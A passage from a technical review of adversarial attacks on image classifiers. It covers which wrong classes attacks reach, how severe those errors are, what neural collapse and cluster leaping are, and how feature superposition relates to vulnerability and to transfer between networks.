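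Hou and colleagues then changed adversarial training to give hard pairs more weight. The share of attacked dogs labelled as cats fell to 30.6%. Under 20-step PGD, the new network's robust accuracy was 58.3%, compared with 51.8% for TRADES, a widely used form of adversarial training. Under AutoAttack the gap was much smaller, at 48.1% compared with 47.3%. AutoAttack also targets each of the nine wrong classes separately, so the new training may have blocked the route PGD usually takes without moving the nearest boundary much.

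Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, analysed 19 adversarially trained networks and found that untargeted attacks led to only a limited number of different classes. They used this finding, along with others about the networks' confidence, to design a new loss that raised the attack's success rate on all 19. The labels from an ordinary untargeted attack therefore don't include every class that an attack could reach.

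### How far the attack travels

A minimum-norm attack stops just inside the first wrong class it reaches. A fixed-budget attack can continue into a class where the loss is higher, and that class may not border the original class.

Mopuri, Shaj and Babu (2020), in *Adversarial Fooling Beyond "Flipping the Label"*, compared how far several attacks pushed the original label down the network's class ranking, using 10,000 correctly classified ImageNet images. For each rank K, they calculated the share of images whose original label fell below K. They plotted these shares up to K = 100 and took the area under the curve. A larger area means the original label fell further.

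| Attack | CaffeNet | GoogLeNet | VGG-19 | ResNet-152 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Universal perturbation | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| FGSM | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| PGD | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.68 | 0.71 |

DeepFool never pushed the original label below third place. This is almost guaranteed for an attack that stops at the boundary, because the original class ties for first place there. It is more informative that DeepFool nearly always swapped the first and second labels, so the new label had usually been the runner-up. On these standard networks, the runner-up usually seems to be the class that DeepFool estimates to be nearest. Melamed and colleagues' successful targets at ranks 18 and 52 came from adversarially trained networks, where the ranking may be a poorer guide to the nearest class.

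Attacks that moved images further also tended to produce wrong classes less related to the original. Mopuri and colleagues scored each pair of labels by Wu–Palmer similarity, which depends on the depth of the two classes' closest shared ancestor in the WordNet tree. They counted an error as severe if the score was below 0.7, as it is for 95% of all class pairs. DeepFool and their version of the Carlini–Wagner attack caused the fewest severe errors. FGSM and PGD caused more, and universal perturbations were among those that caused the most. Still, PGD often changed one dog class to another, so an image pushed past the first boundary doesn't always leave its group of related classes.

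*Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026) tests whether a second, untargeted attack on an adversarial image can recover its original label. This can work if the image lies just across the boundary from its original class, because that boundary is then the nearest one to cross. Recovery is harder after targeted attacks, which usually move the image further from its original class. In some failures with low-ranked targets, other classes lay between the region the attack had reached and the original class's region.

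Universal perturbations, which are the same for every image, tend to push images toward a few dominant labels. When Mopuri and colleagues applied one to all 50,000 validation images, GoogLeNet assigned them to only 17% of the ImageNet classes.

The wrong class also depends on the type of image. *Revisiting Adversarial Training under Hyperspectral Image* (2025) studies images that record many narrow bands of the spectrum, as used in remote sensing. Adversarially trained networks misclassified inputs from many classes as one dominant class, which did not happen with ordinary photographs. On one hyperspectral dataset, for example, a disproportionate share of the inputs mistaken for meadow were bare soil.

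### Should confusing two dog breeds count?

The usual success rate counts a beagle labelled as a basset hound the same as a beagle labelled as a viaduct. Ozbulak and colleagues describe many of their transferring examples as plausible misclassifications and question whether these should count as adversarial successes. Excluding these would noticeably change the results, because errors from one canine class to another make up 15.6% of their total count.

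In *Addressing Mistake Severity in Neural Networks with Semantic Knowledge*, Abreu, Vaska and Helus (2022) give a practical reason to weight errors by severity. A household robot that mistakes a phone for a plate might put it in the dishwasher, while putting a place mat there would do little harm. *Improving Hierarchical Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (2021) proposes a simpler rule that counts an attack as a hierarchical success only if the new label belongs to a different coarse class.

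The main objection is that relatedness is a poor measure of harm. Ozbulak and colleagues contrast a confusion of dog breeds with a road-sign error that causes an accident. But two road signs are closely related in any sensible hierarchy, so that error would count as mild if scored by relatedness. *Typographic Attacks in a Multi-Image Setting* (2025), which studies attacks that use misleading text, counts every misclassification for this reason. Mopuri and colleagues, who favour severity scores, also accept that all label changes are equally bad in terms of robustness, since a robust classifier should not change its prediction at all.

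Researchers also need to choose a measure of similarity between classes. Filus and Cruz-Duarte (2025), in *Semantically Guided Adversarial Testing of Vision Models Using Language Models*, point out that some parts of WordNet are less refined than others and that many distant pairs of classes get identical scores. WordNet also ignores appearance. In one of Mopuri and colleagues' examples, DeepFool made the network confuse brain coral and jackfruit, which are far apart in WordNet but have similar bumpy surfaces. The alternative is to compare the network's own weight vectors for the two classes. The pair scored 0.23 by that measure, while 95% of pairs score below 0.1. But this measure tends to rate classes as similar when the network is prone to confusing them, so it is better suited to explaining errors than to judging how serious they are.

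Average severity can also be misleading when networks make different numbers of errors. On CIFAR-100, which sorts 100 classes into 20 groups, Abreu and colleagues found that an adversarially trained network's mistakes were considerably more severe on average than a standard network's. This fits Paiton and colleagues' suggestion that after adversarial training, which classes are neighbours depends less on their meaning. But Abreu and colleagues averaged severity only over the images each network got wrong. Suppose one network makes 80 errors on 100 images, 20 of them severe, and another makes 30 errors, 12 of them severe. The second makes fewer severe errors but has the worse average, because 40% of its errors are severe, compared with 25% for the first. Reporting severe errors as a share of all images would avoid this problem.

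A mild error doesn't show that a severe one was out of reach, because an untargeted attack reports whichever error it finds first. The distance that matters for a hierarchical score is

d_out(x) = minimum of d_t(x) over all classes t outside the correct group

The distance from an image x to the nearest class outside a group of similar classes can never be smaller than d(x), the distance to the nearest wrong class of any kind, but it may be only slightly larger. Filus and Cruz-Duarte ran five targeted attacks on three ImageNet networks. When the target was the class most similar to the correct one according to WordNet, the attacks reached it 55.6% of the time on average. When it was the least similar class, they still succeeded 39% to 44% of the time, depending on the measure of similarity. Anyone who ignores errors within a group should therefore rerun the attack with targets outside it,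 because deleting those errors from an ordinary untargeted test would make the network look safer than it is.

Tests on vision-language models support this. *Hierarchically Robust Zero-shot Vision-language Models* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested versions of CLIP that earlier researchers had adversarially trained on specific classes such as "horse" and "zebra". These models did poorly against attacks on the broader class, such as "equine", and the same perturbations often changed the specific label as well. CLIP compares the image with a separate written description for each broad class, so the boundary around "equine" need not follow the outer edges of "horse" and "zebra".

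*Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) gives individual examples from models that write captions. After an untargeted attack with a budget of 8/255, one model described a baseball player at bat as a man in a wheelchair holding luggage. No count comparable to that of Ozbulak and colleagues seems to exist for these models. Captions don't come from a fixed list of classes, so a similar count would first need a rule for deciding when two descriptions are related.

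## What attacks do to the final layer's class clusters

The last step of a classifier is simple. The earlier layers turn an image x into a vector h(x), its last-layer representation, and the logit of each class c is a weighted sum of the numbers in that vector plus a constant:

f_c(x) = w_c · h(x) + b_c

The boundary between two classes is therefore flat in the space of these representations, and any curvature in image space comes from the earlier layers. Long training also arranges the representations in a very regular pattern, known as neural collapse. Researchers can use attacks to test whether this pattern makes a network harder to fool.

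### Neural collapse

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, discovered the pattern. They trained three types of network on seven image collections, including CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and continued long after the networks labelled practically all the training images correctly. Let μ_c be the average representation of the training images in class c (the class centre), μ_G the average over all classes, and C the number of classes. Four things happened as training continued:

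1. **The classes shrank to points.** The representation of every training image approached its class centre: h(x) → μ_c.
2. **The centres spread out evenly.** The lengths ‖μ_c − μ_G‖ became equal, and the cosine of the angle between any two of the vectors μ_c − μ_G approached −1/(C − 1).
3. **The weights lined up with the centres.** w_c / ‖w_c‖ → (μ_c − μ_G) / ‖μ_c − μ_G‖.
4. **The label became that of the nearest centre.** The class with the largest w_c · h + b_c became the class with the smallest ‖h − μ_c‖.

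When the classes are the same size, the vectors μ_c − μ_G add up to zero, which determines the cosine. If each has length 1 and every pair has cosine s, the squared length of their sum is C + C(C − 1)s, which is zero only if s = −1/(C − 1). Two classes end up at opposite points, three form an equilateral triangle and four a regular tetrahedron. The general shape is called a simplex.

For the ten classes of CIFAR-10, the angle between any two class centres, measured from the overall average, is 96.4° (a cosine of −1/9). If each centre is 1 unit from that average, any two are about 1.49 apart, and the boundary between them is halfway, about 0.75 from each. Papyan and colleagues point out that this symmetry means no two classes should be easier to confuse than any other two.

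### Leaping to another cluster

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested what attacks do to the simplex. They trained a VGG network and a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 for 400 epochs, then attacked the training images with ten steps of PGD and an l-infinity budget of 8/255. They used training images because those are the ones whose features collapse. For comparison, they also tested random noise with a standard deviation of 8/255. On CIFAR-10, this noise typically has an l2 length of 1.74, the maximum the attack allows.

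The noise barely disturbed the clusters. The untargeted attack reduced accuracy to 0%, and the simplex disappeared when the researchers grouped the attacked images by their true class. The representations may still have been orderly. If an attack moves some dog images to the cat cluster and others to the deer cluster, their average lies between the two clusters, even if no individual image does.

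Su and colleagues therefore regrouped the images by their new, incorrect labels. The average of each group pointed in nearly the same direction as the original centre of the class with that label. The attack had moved the representations from one cluster to the neighbourhood of another, which they call "cluster leaping". An untargeted attack only has to lower the score of the correct class, so it could have left the images somewhere between the clusters.

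But the new groups were uneven in size. CIFAR-10 has 5,000 training images per class, but the attack produced some labels more often than others, and on CIFAR-100 some labels can disappear. Su and colleagues show the counts in bar charts for one training run and don't summarize the imbalance in a single number. Because the simplex pattern assumes classes of equal size, uneven groups distort the usual measures of collapse.

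To keep the groups equal in size, the researchers added targeted attacks that moved images from each class to the next one in the list, and from the last class to the first. The attacks succeeded on every image. The centres of the attacked groups were again separated by equal angles and lined up with the weight vectors of their target classes. But their lengths differed, and the images in each group were more scattered than the originals. Only the average direction of the attacked images almost exactly matched the target's centre, although the paper describes the images themselves as landing there.

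Some target classes were unrelated to the original class, such as ship for images of horses. A budget of 8/255 is therefore large enough to reach classes that an untargeted attack might rarely produce.

The size of the budget also helps explain the leap. On CIFAR-10, a perturbation of 8/255 can have an l2 norm about ten times the 0.17 that Carlini and Wagner's attack needed on average, so PGD can continue well past the boundary. A minimum-norm attack should instead stop about halfway between two centres. Consistent with this, Su and colleagues found that smaller budgets disrupted the simplex less.

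Pócoš, Bečková and Farkaš (2022) compared PGD and Carlini–Wagner attacks in *Examining the Proximity of Adversarial Examples to Class Manifolds in Deep Networks*. At each layer, they found the training images most similar to each attacked image, counting only those from the correct class and the class the network had wrongly predicted. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations had an average l2 length of 1.46, and after several layers almost all the neighbours came from the wrong class. Carlini–Wagner perturbations averaged 0.21, and the attacked images often had more neighbours from the correct class even near the last hidden layer, so not every adversarial example moves into the wrong class's cluster.

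Universal perturbations can also move representations together. *FG-UAP* (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) looks for a single perturbation that makes the last-layer representations of many images as different as possible from the originals, measured by cosine similarity. With an l-infinity limit of 10/255, the attack fooled GoogLeNet on 91.5% of ImageNet images and ResNet-152 on 95.6%, compared with 78.9% and 84.0% for the original universal algorithm. Although the method doesn't specify a target, the perturbed representations gathered around one direction, which would explain why universal perturbations produce a few dominant labels. Ye and colleagues attribute the method's success to neural collapse, but that can't be the full explanation, because collapse removes differences within a class and a universal perturbation has to work across classes.

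### Clusters after adversarial training

Su and colleagues repeated their measurements on adversarially trained networks, which learned to label all the training images correctly with and without perturbations. The class centres of the unaltered images formed a simplex, as did those of the perturbed images, and by the end of training the two sets of centres were practically the same. The perturbed images were more scattered around their centres. The angle between matching centres grew early in training, when the network had begun to form clusters but attacks could still move images out of them, and then shrank.

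This alignment holds only for training images. The adversarially trained networks labelled fewer than 40% of attacked test images correctly, and the attacked images' representations didn't form a simplex.

TRADES, another form of adversarial training, gave a different result. Its loss has one term for errors on unaltered images and another for differences between the network's predictions on unaltered and perturbed versions of the same image. Training reduced both terms to nearly zero, but the scatter within classes remained about ten times as large as after ordinary adversarial training, and no simplex formed. TRADES networks are still robust, so robustness doesn't require collapse. Collapse isn't sufficient either, because standard networks collapse but have no robustness to this attack. *CÆNL* (2026), a paper on using collapse to guide training, therefore treats robustness as a separate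 question to test by experiment.

### Early layers and attacked images

Representations in earlier layers also form clusters, though looser ones. Su and colleagues computed the class centres at each layer from unaltered training images, then gave each attacked image the label of the nearest centre. In the early layers of the standard CIFAR-10 networks, this method labelled about 40% of the attacked images correctly, for both training and test images, compared with 10% for guessing. Accuracy fell quickly in later layers.

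In *Are classical deep neural networks weakly adversarially robust?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) found something similar using APGD and the same budget. They first used the representations to detect which images had been attacked, then classified those images by a vote among three of the earlier layers.

| Network | Full network, attacked | Detection and vote, attacked | Detection and vote, unaltered |
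|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 4.9% | 44.2% | 82.8% |
| ResNet-18 | 4.9% | 46.1% | 80.0% |

Sun and colleagues conclude that standard networks have some inherent robustness. But their attack was designed to fool the full network, not the classifier built from its early layers. They also chose the layers by accuracy on attacked images, so the results may be slightly better than they would be on a new attack.

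In *Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024), attacks on the final output raised the probability of the wrong class only in the very last layers. Attacks on early layers fooled those layers but not the middle or late ones. The 40% figure therefore shows that early layers keep much of the information about the correct class, but it doesn't measure their robust accuracy.

Retraining experiments seem to conflict with this finding. *Identifying Layers Susceptible to Adversarial Attacks* (2021) reports that adversarially retraining only the early layers made networks much less vulnerable, while retraining only the late layers didn't make them robust. It concludes that the vulnerability comes mainly from the early layers. The two findings are compatible if early layers let through a small disturbance that later layers amplify. The disturbance may be too small to change which centre is nearest in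 an early layer, yet retraining that layer could remove it before it grows.

### Wide separation and short distances

Papyan and colleagues expected collapse to improve robustness, because a simplex keeps the classes far apart and limits how much the final weights can amplify noise. They used DeepFool to measure how far 100 test images were from the decision boundary for each of 21 combinations of network and dataset. After the networks reached nearly zero training error, the length of the perturbation relative to the image grew by a median of 0.025 and a mean of 0.245. The gap between the two suggests that a few networks account for most of the gain. Mickisch and colleagues, also using DeepFool, had found that the distance shrank during training, but they trained for far fewer epochs.

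Even if collapse does increase the distance somewhat, the argument from the simplex covers only the last step, from the representation to the logits. Suppose the representation has to move a distance m to cross a boundary, and the earlier layers can stretch the distance between two images by at most a factor K. Then the boundary distance in image space satisfies

d(x) ≥ m / K

A large m guarantees a large d(x) only if K is small, and collapse doesn't limit K.

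A network with one input number shows how little the final layer may reveal. Suppose the training images of two classes are at x = −1 and x = 1, and the representation is

h(x) = tanh(100(x − b))

The boundary is at x = b, where h is zero. With b = 0, the two images have final-layer representations extremely close to −1 and 1, which form a perfect simplex for two classes, and each image is 1 unit from the boundary. With b = 0.9, the representations are still extremely close to −1 and 1, but the image at x = 1 is only 0.1 from the boundary.

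In real networks, the stretching depends heavily on direction. In Su and colleagues' experiment, random noise hardly moved the representations, while PGD perturbations no larger in l2 norm moved them to another cluster. Other studies found that the effect builds up through the layers. *Exploring Layerwise Adversarial Robustness Through the Lens of t-SNE* (2024) cites earlier work in which a layer-by-layer similarity score was typically high in the early layers of undefended networks and fell close to zero at the final layer. *Diminishing the Effect of Adversarial Perturbations via Refining Feature Representation* (2019) found that a nearest-neighbour classifier was less accurate on attacked images at deeper layers.

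### Why attacks still favour related classes

The previous section showed that untargeted attacks usually cause dog images to be misclassified as other dog breeds on ImageNet, or as cats on CIFAR-10. If every pair of classes is equally far apart, the wrong labels might instead be expected to spread evenly across classes.

A perfect simplex makes distances equal only in the final layer. With exact collapse, every wrong logit is below the correct one by the same amount. But the distance in image space also depends on how fast each gap closes as the image changes, which the earlier layers determine. If the gap closes five times as fast for cats as for trucks, the cat boundary is about a fifth as far from a dog image as the truck boundary.

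There is good evidence that earlier layers group related classes together. Doimo, Ansuini and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical nucleation in deep neural networks*, followed 90,000 ImageNet training images through a ResNet152. By layer 97, the images had separated into two large groups, roughly animals and man-made objects. Only after layer 142 did these split into groups of related classes, such as kinds of spider or dog, and then into single classes. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* (2025) describes the same sequence. The network therefore separates two dog breeds only in its late layers, which could make it easier for a small change to an image to switch the predicted breed. On CIFAR-10, the classes separate more gradually.

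Pócoš and colleagues connect this kind of grouping to attacks. On MNIST, they found that unaltered images were closer, on average, to the class the attack later produced than to the other wrong classes. But this doesn't show that the grouping in early layers causes the errors, because the same similarities may persist in the final layer.

The other explanation is that collapse is incomplete, so related classes remain slightly closer together in the final layer. In Doimo and colleagues' network, only about 72% of an image's nearest neighbours in that layer belonged to its own class, and related animals were still next to each other. Hou and colleagues found cats and dogs close together in a two-dimensional map of last-layer representations, though such maps can distort distances. Hou and colleagues' explanation of why PGD favours related classes also depends on incomplete collapse, since exact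 collapse would give all the wrong classes the same probability at the start of the attack.

Small differences within a cluster that looks collapsed can carry a lot of information about the images. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) merged the ten CIFAR-10 classes into five arbitrary pairs, such as airplanes with dogs, and trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels. The representations formed five clusters, but each contained two smaller ones that matched the original classes and were still visible after 1,000 epochs. They found these smaller clusters automatically, trained a linear classifier on them, and recovered the ten original classes with over 93% accuracy on test images. The experiment does not show that cat images lean towards the dog centre.

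Collapse is also much weaker on new images. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) found that it failed on CIFAR-10 test images, and Su and colleagues confirmed this. Adversarial training doesn't remove the preference for related classes. *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that, under attack, adversarially trained networks often confuse cats and dogs but almost never mistake dogs for trucks.

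Incomplete collapse has the most direct support as an explanation for errors on new images, because the class clusters aren't equally spaced there. It may not be the whole explanation, since Su and colleagues' untargeted attacks also produced some wrong labels more often than others on training images, where collapse was nearly complete. Earlier layers probably contribute too. The study's counts show how often each wrong label occurred but not which classes the images came from. Recording both for the training images of a fully collapsed network would show whether attacks still tend to produce labels from related classes when the final layer no longer favours them.

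## Networks that store more features than they have dimensions

The simplex in the previous section, with C class centres at equal angles, needs at least C − 1 dimensions. Many classifiers have fewer. ResNet-18, for example, computes the logits of 1,000 ImageNet classes from a 512-dimensional representation, so the class directions cannot all be perpendicular. Some researchers think this overlap is itself a cause of adversarial examples, because moving a representation along one direction also changes its projection onto every direction that overlaps with it.

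### Features, superposition and interference

A feature is a property of the input that a network detects, such as a curve in an image or the fact that a text is in French. Many researchers assume that a layer represents each feature as a direction v_i, and that its activations are roughly a weighted sum of these directions:

h = a_1 v_1 + … + a_M v_M

Here a_i says how strongly feature i is present. If the directions have length 1, a later layer can read feature j by taking the dot product with v_j:

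v_j · h = a_j + Σ a_i (v_i · v_j)

The sum over all the other features is called interference. It is zero if the directions are perpendicular, but a layer with d dimensions has room for only d perpendicular directions. A layer uses superposition when it stores more than d features and later layers can still approximately recover them.

In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed that small networks learn to store more features than they have dimensions when the features are sparse, meaning absent from most inputs. They gave a network five features to store in two dimensions. It stored only the two most important when all the features were usually present, but it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon, when each was absent 90% of the time. This works because sparse features seldom interfere with each other, and a nonlinear activation can remove small amounts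 of interference.

An attacker can activate many overlapping features at once, which ordinary inputs almost never do. Suppose a layer stores 100 features in 20 dimensions, spread as evenly as possible, so that each direction overlaps with every other by about 0.2, positively or negatively. If an attacker changes every input slightly, choosing each sign to push one feature's reading the same way, that reading can change by √(1 + 99 × 0.2²), or about 2.2, times the l2 length of the perturbation. If the directions were perpendicular, it could change by at most that length.

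This calculation leaves out the nonlinear activation, but Elhage and colleagues found a similar effect in networks that had one. With perturbations a tenth as long as the average input, vulnerability more than tripled as superposition formed. They hesitated to say how much of real networks' vulnerability superposition explains.

Large networks may not rely on superposition. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, calls it a hypothesis rather than an established fact for large language models. The usual evidence is that single neurons respond to several unrelated things, but this can happen without superposition. The last layer of a classifier is easier to study because each class has a known weight vector, and researchers can calculate how much these vectors overlap.

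### The best perturbation in a linear network

Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used the last layer for this reason. (An earlier section mentioned the 2025 draft of their paper.) They began with a network that has two linear layers. A matrix W_e turns the input x into a shorter representation, and each class c has a weight vector w_c that turns the representation into a logit:

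h = W_e x, f_c(x) = w_c · h

Suppose the network gives x the label j, and an attacker wants to raise the logit of class k relative to that of j. A perturbation δ changes the representation by W_e δ, so it changes f_k − f_j by

(w_k − w_j) · W_e δ = g · δ, where g = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g · δ is at most ‖g‖ ‖δ‖, and it reaches this value only when δ points in the same direction as g. The best perturbation with an l2 length of ε is therefore

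δ = ε g / ‖g‖

The i-th component of δ is proportional to v_i · (w_k − w_j), where v_i is the i-th column of W_e. So δ changes even an input unrelated to classes j and k if that input's direction, v_i, is not orthogonal to w_k − w_j.

The formula also applies to networks without superposition. The gradient of f_c is W_eᵀw_c, so g is the difference between two logit gradients, which is the direction in which DeepFool steps. Superposition affects g through the overlaps, which determine the other inputs that the attack changes.

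### Four classes in two dimensions

Take a network with four inputs, one per class, where the correct label is the class with the largest input. The network stores the classes in two dimensions, along the directions (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), and uses the same directions to compute the logits. The representation is (x₁ − x₃, x₂ − x₄), and the logits are

f₁ = x₁ − x₃, f₂ = x₂ − x₄, f₃ = x₃ − x₁, f₄ = x₄ − x₂

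This works well as long as opposite classes seldom have large inputs at the same time.

For an attack from class 1 to class 2, w₂ − w₁ is (−1, 1). Its dot products with the four directions are −1, 1, 1 and −1, so the best perturbation is

δ = (−, +, +, −) ε/2

All four inputs change by the same amount, including those of classes 3 and 4. The gap f₂ − f₁ equals x₂ − x₄ − x₁ + x₃, and each change adds ε/2 to it, for a total of 2ε. The true evidence gap, x₂ − x₁, increases by only ε. The table gives an example with ε = 0.12.

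| Input | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ | x₄ | f₁ | f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Perturbed | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.58 | 0.62 |

The network now chooses class 2, although x₁ is still the largest input.

With four dimensions, the network could give each class its own perpendicular direction, and each logit would equal its input. The best perturbation would change only x₁ and x₂, and both gaps would move by √2 ε. The label of the input in the table would change at ε = 0.14 instead of 0.10, but by then x₂ would be as large as x₁. In this example, superposition moves the boundary closer to the input, so the label changes before the correct answer does.

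### Tests on a task with known answers

Stevinson and colleagues trained networks on a larger version of this task, in which each class has several inputs and the correct label is the class with the largest total. The inputs were sparse, and the representation had fewer dimensions than there were classes. The networks reached over 95% accuracy. Since the correct label can be recalculated after any change to the inputs, the researchers counted an attack as successful only if the network's label changed while the correct label stayed the same.

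They ran untargeted PGD with an l2 budget of 0.2 and compared each successful perturbation with the formula's prediction. The average cosine similarity was 0.97 for 6 classes in 2 dimensions, 0.96 for 30 in 10 and 0.92 for 90 in 30, compared with about zero for random directions. Adding a ReLU activation and a bias to the output did not change the results for the two larger sizes.

This agreement is less impressive than it looks because a linear network's gradients are the same everywhere, so a competent gradient attack should find nearly the best direction with or without superposition. Attacks that don't use exact gradients are a slightly harder test, and their perturbations were also partly aligned with the predicted direction. For 90 classes in 30 dimensions, the cosine was 0.79 for an attack that estimates gradients from small random changes and 0.55 for Square Attack.

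When the researchers removed the compression by giving the representation as many dimensions as there were classes, the networks learned perpendicular directions, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded at any budget they tried. The researchers also varied the number of classes per dimension and measured robust accuracy at a budget of 0.2.

| Size of the representation | 1 class per dimension | 2 per dimension | 3 per dimension | 4 per dimension |
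|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| 5 dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

The added classes can't be the main reason for the decline in robust accuracy, although they could lower it even without superposition by giving the largest total more close competitors. The network with ten classes in five dimensions is far more robust than the one with six classes in two dimensions, at 87.2% compared with 31.0%. However, these networks also differ in their number of dimensions. In their survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) make a similar point about the 1,000 failed attacks, noting that the experiment removed superposition by changing the network's width relative to the number of classes, not by rearranging the directions at a fixed width.

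In another experiment, Stevinson and colleagues kept one class direction perpendicular to all the others during training. Attacks between the remaining classes then did not change that class's inputs, as the formula predicts.

### Why attacks transfer

The same theory gives an explanation of transfer. A second four-class network could also use two dimensions but place class 4 opposite class 1 and class 3 opposite class 2, so that its representation is (x₁ − x₄, x₂ − x₃). The perturbation from the example above lowers x₁ and x₄ by the same amount and raises x₂ and x₃ by the same amount, so this representation doesn't change. An attack that is optimal for the first network therefore has no effect on the second, even though both store the same four classes in two dimensions.

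If the two networks arrange the classes in the same way, the attack transfers perfectly. Stevinson and colleagues prove this for networks that differ only by a rotation or reflection Q of the representation. The second network has QW_e in place of W_e and Qw_c in place of w_c, and since QᵀQ is the identity matrix, Q drops out:

(QW_e)ᵀ(Qw_k − Qw_j) = W_eᵀ(w_k − w_j)

However, the proof covers only an extreme case. Q also cancels out of the logits, so the two networks compute exactly the same function and every attack must transfer. The practical questions are how similar separately trained networks become and whether transfer increases with that similarity.

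The researchers trained ten networks on each of three kinds of data, with seven classes in two dimensions, and tested attacks on all 45 pairs within each group of ten. In the first dataset, all inputs were independent. In the "paired" one, certain pairs of classes tended to be active together. In the "global" one, the classes formed a ring, and neighbours on the ring were often active together. A network makes fewer mistakes if classes that are often active together don't interfere much, so correlations in the data limit which arrangements are useful. The table also shows how similar the networks' arrangements were, which the researchers measured with six classes instead of seven.

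| Data | Similarity of arrangements | Successful transfers |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 98% |

This is good evidence that shared geometry can cause transfer, because the researchers controlled the data and kept the rest of the task the same. It also fits an early guess by Elhage and colleagues that attacks might transfer if correlations between features largely determine how networks arrange them. The evidence for image classifiers is less direct. Stevinson and colleagues found that vision transformers trained from different random starting points arranged the CIFAR-10 classes in similar ways, but they didn't test whether attacks transferred better between models with more similar arrangements.

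The similarity also depends on how well the networks have learned the task. Networks that started from a transformer pretrained on millions of ImageNet pictures reached close to 100% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Their class directions were about equally spaced, as in neural collapse, and the order of the directions differed between runs. If class geometry is the main cause of transfer, attacks should transfer less well between these networks, so measuring that transfer would help test the theory.

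### Vision transformers with a narrow last layer

An image classifier has many nonlinear layers before the last one, so the formula for linear networks may not apply. Stevinson and colleagues inserted a narrow layer with m dimensions just before the logits of a vision transformer and trained the whole network from scratch. They then checked whether the overlaps between class directions predict the side effects of an attack. Suppose an attack changes a truck into a car. For every other class c, the last layer's weights predict a side effect of

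w_c · (w_car − w_truck)

The researchers compared this with the actual effect of the perturbation on the logit of class c, estimated from the gradient of that logit at the original image. In one example, the attack also raised the logit for ship and lowered the one for horse, as predicted. The table gives average results for CIFAR-10, with PGD attacks at an l-infinity budget of 2/255. Overlap is the average absolute value of the cosine between two class directions.

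| Dimensions | Overlap | Correlation with prediction | Accuracy, unaltered | Accuracy, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 57.6% | 11.5% |
| 3 | 0.43 | 0.81 | 78.2% | 12.9% |
| 5 | 0.23 | 0.59 | 87.5% | 13.4% |
| 10 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 89.1% | 13.8% |

The correlation also fell on the other datasets as the layer got wider. On CIFAR-100, for example, it fell from 0.61 to 0.34. The same trend appeared in two other architectures, ResNet-50 and MLP-Mixer. ResNet-50 kept an accuracy of at least 94.5% on CIFAR-10 even when the layer had only two dimensions, so poor accuracy doesn't explain the high correlations in narrow layers.

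However, some of the trend would appear regardless of what made the networks vulnerable. To turn a truck into a car, an attack has to move the representation roughly from one class direction towards the other. In two dimensions, it has few other ways to move, so its side effects on the remaining classes are largely fixed, whereas in ten dimensions it has much more freedom. The predicted side effects are also smaller in ten dimensions, because the average overlap of 0.12 is close to the 0.11 of a perfect ten-class simplex, for which they are all zero.

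The last column is a bigger problem for the theory. Widening the layer from two dimensions to ten cut the overlap to a fifth but didn't make the network harder to fool. The attack changed the labels of about 80% of the correctly classified images in the narrowest network and about 85% in the widest. Stevinson and colleagues use the same figures to argue that vulnerability isn't just a result of low capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred and noisy images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack hardly changed. Their argument is fair, but the figures also show that overlap between class directions in the last layer isn't what makes these transformers vulnerable. The overlap mainly affects what else happens to the logits when an attack succeeds.

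The researchers also trained transformers without the narrow layer and varied the weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Stronger weight decay made the representations occupy fewer dimensions, and the correlation rose.

| Weight decay | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dimensions holding 95% of the variance | 29 | 12 | 10 | 9 | 8 | 6 |
| Correlation with prediction | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.40 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

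They conclude that ordinary regularization may accidentally make networks more vulnerable. But this experiment measured only the correlation, and the narrow-layer networks were no easier to fool even though their correlation was high. Measuring robust accuracy at each level of weight decay would be a better test.

### Overlap and the nearest wrong class

The overlaps may help to explain why untargeted attacks favour related classes. Stevinson and colleagues found that the transformers placed similar classes, such as cat and dog, closer together than other pairs. Suppose all the class directions have length 1 and an image's representation lies along its own class direction, at a distance s from the origin. The boundary with another class lies halfway between the two directions, so if the angle between them is θ, the distance from the representation to the boundary is

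s · sin(θ/2)

The distance to the boundary is 0.38s when the two class directions are 45° apart, 0.71s when they are 90° apart and s when they are opposite. A dog's representation is therefore closest to the boundaries with classes whose directions overlap strongly with that of "dog". As with neural collapse, the calculation covers only the last layer and does not give the distance in image space.

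### Changing superposition and robustness in turn

Gorton and Lewis (2025) suggest in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* that superposition in any layer, not only among the classes in the last one, may be the main cause of adversarial examples. An attack could exploit interference in one layer to create false feature readings, which the next layer would amplify.

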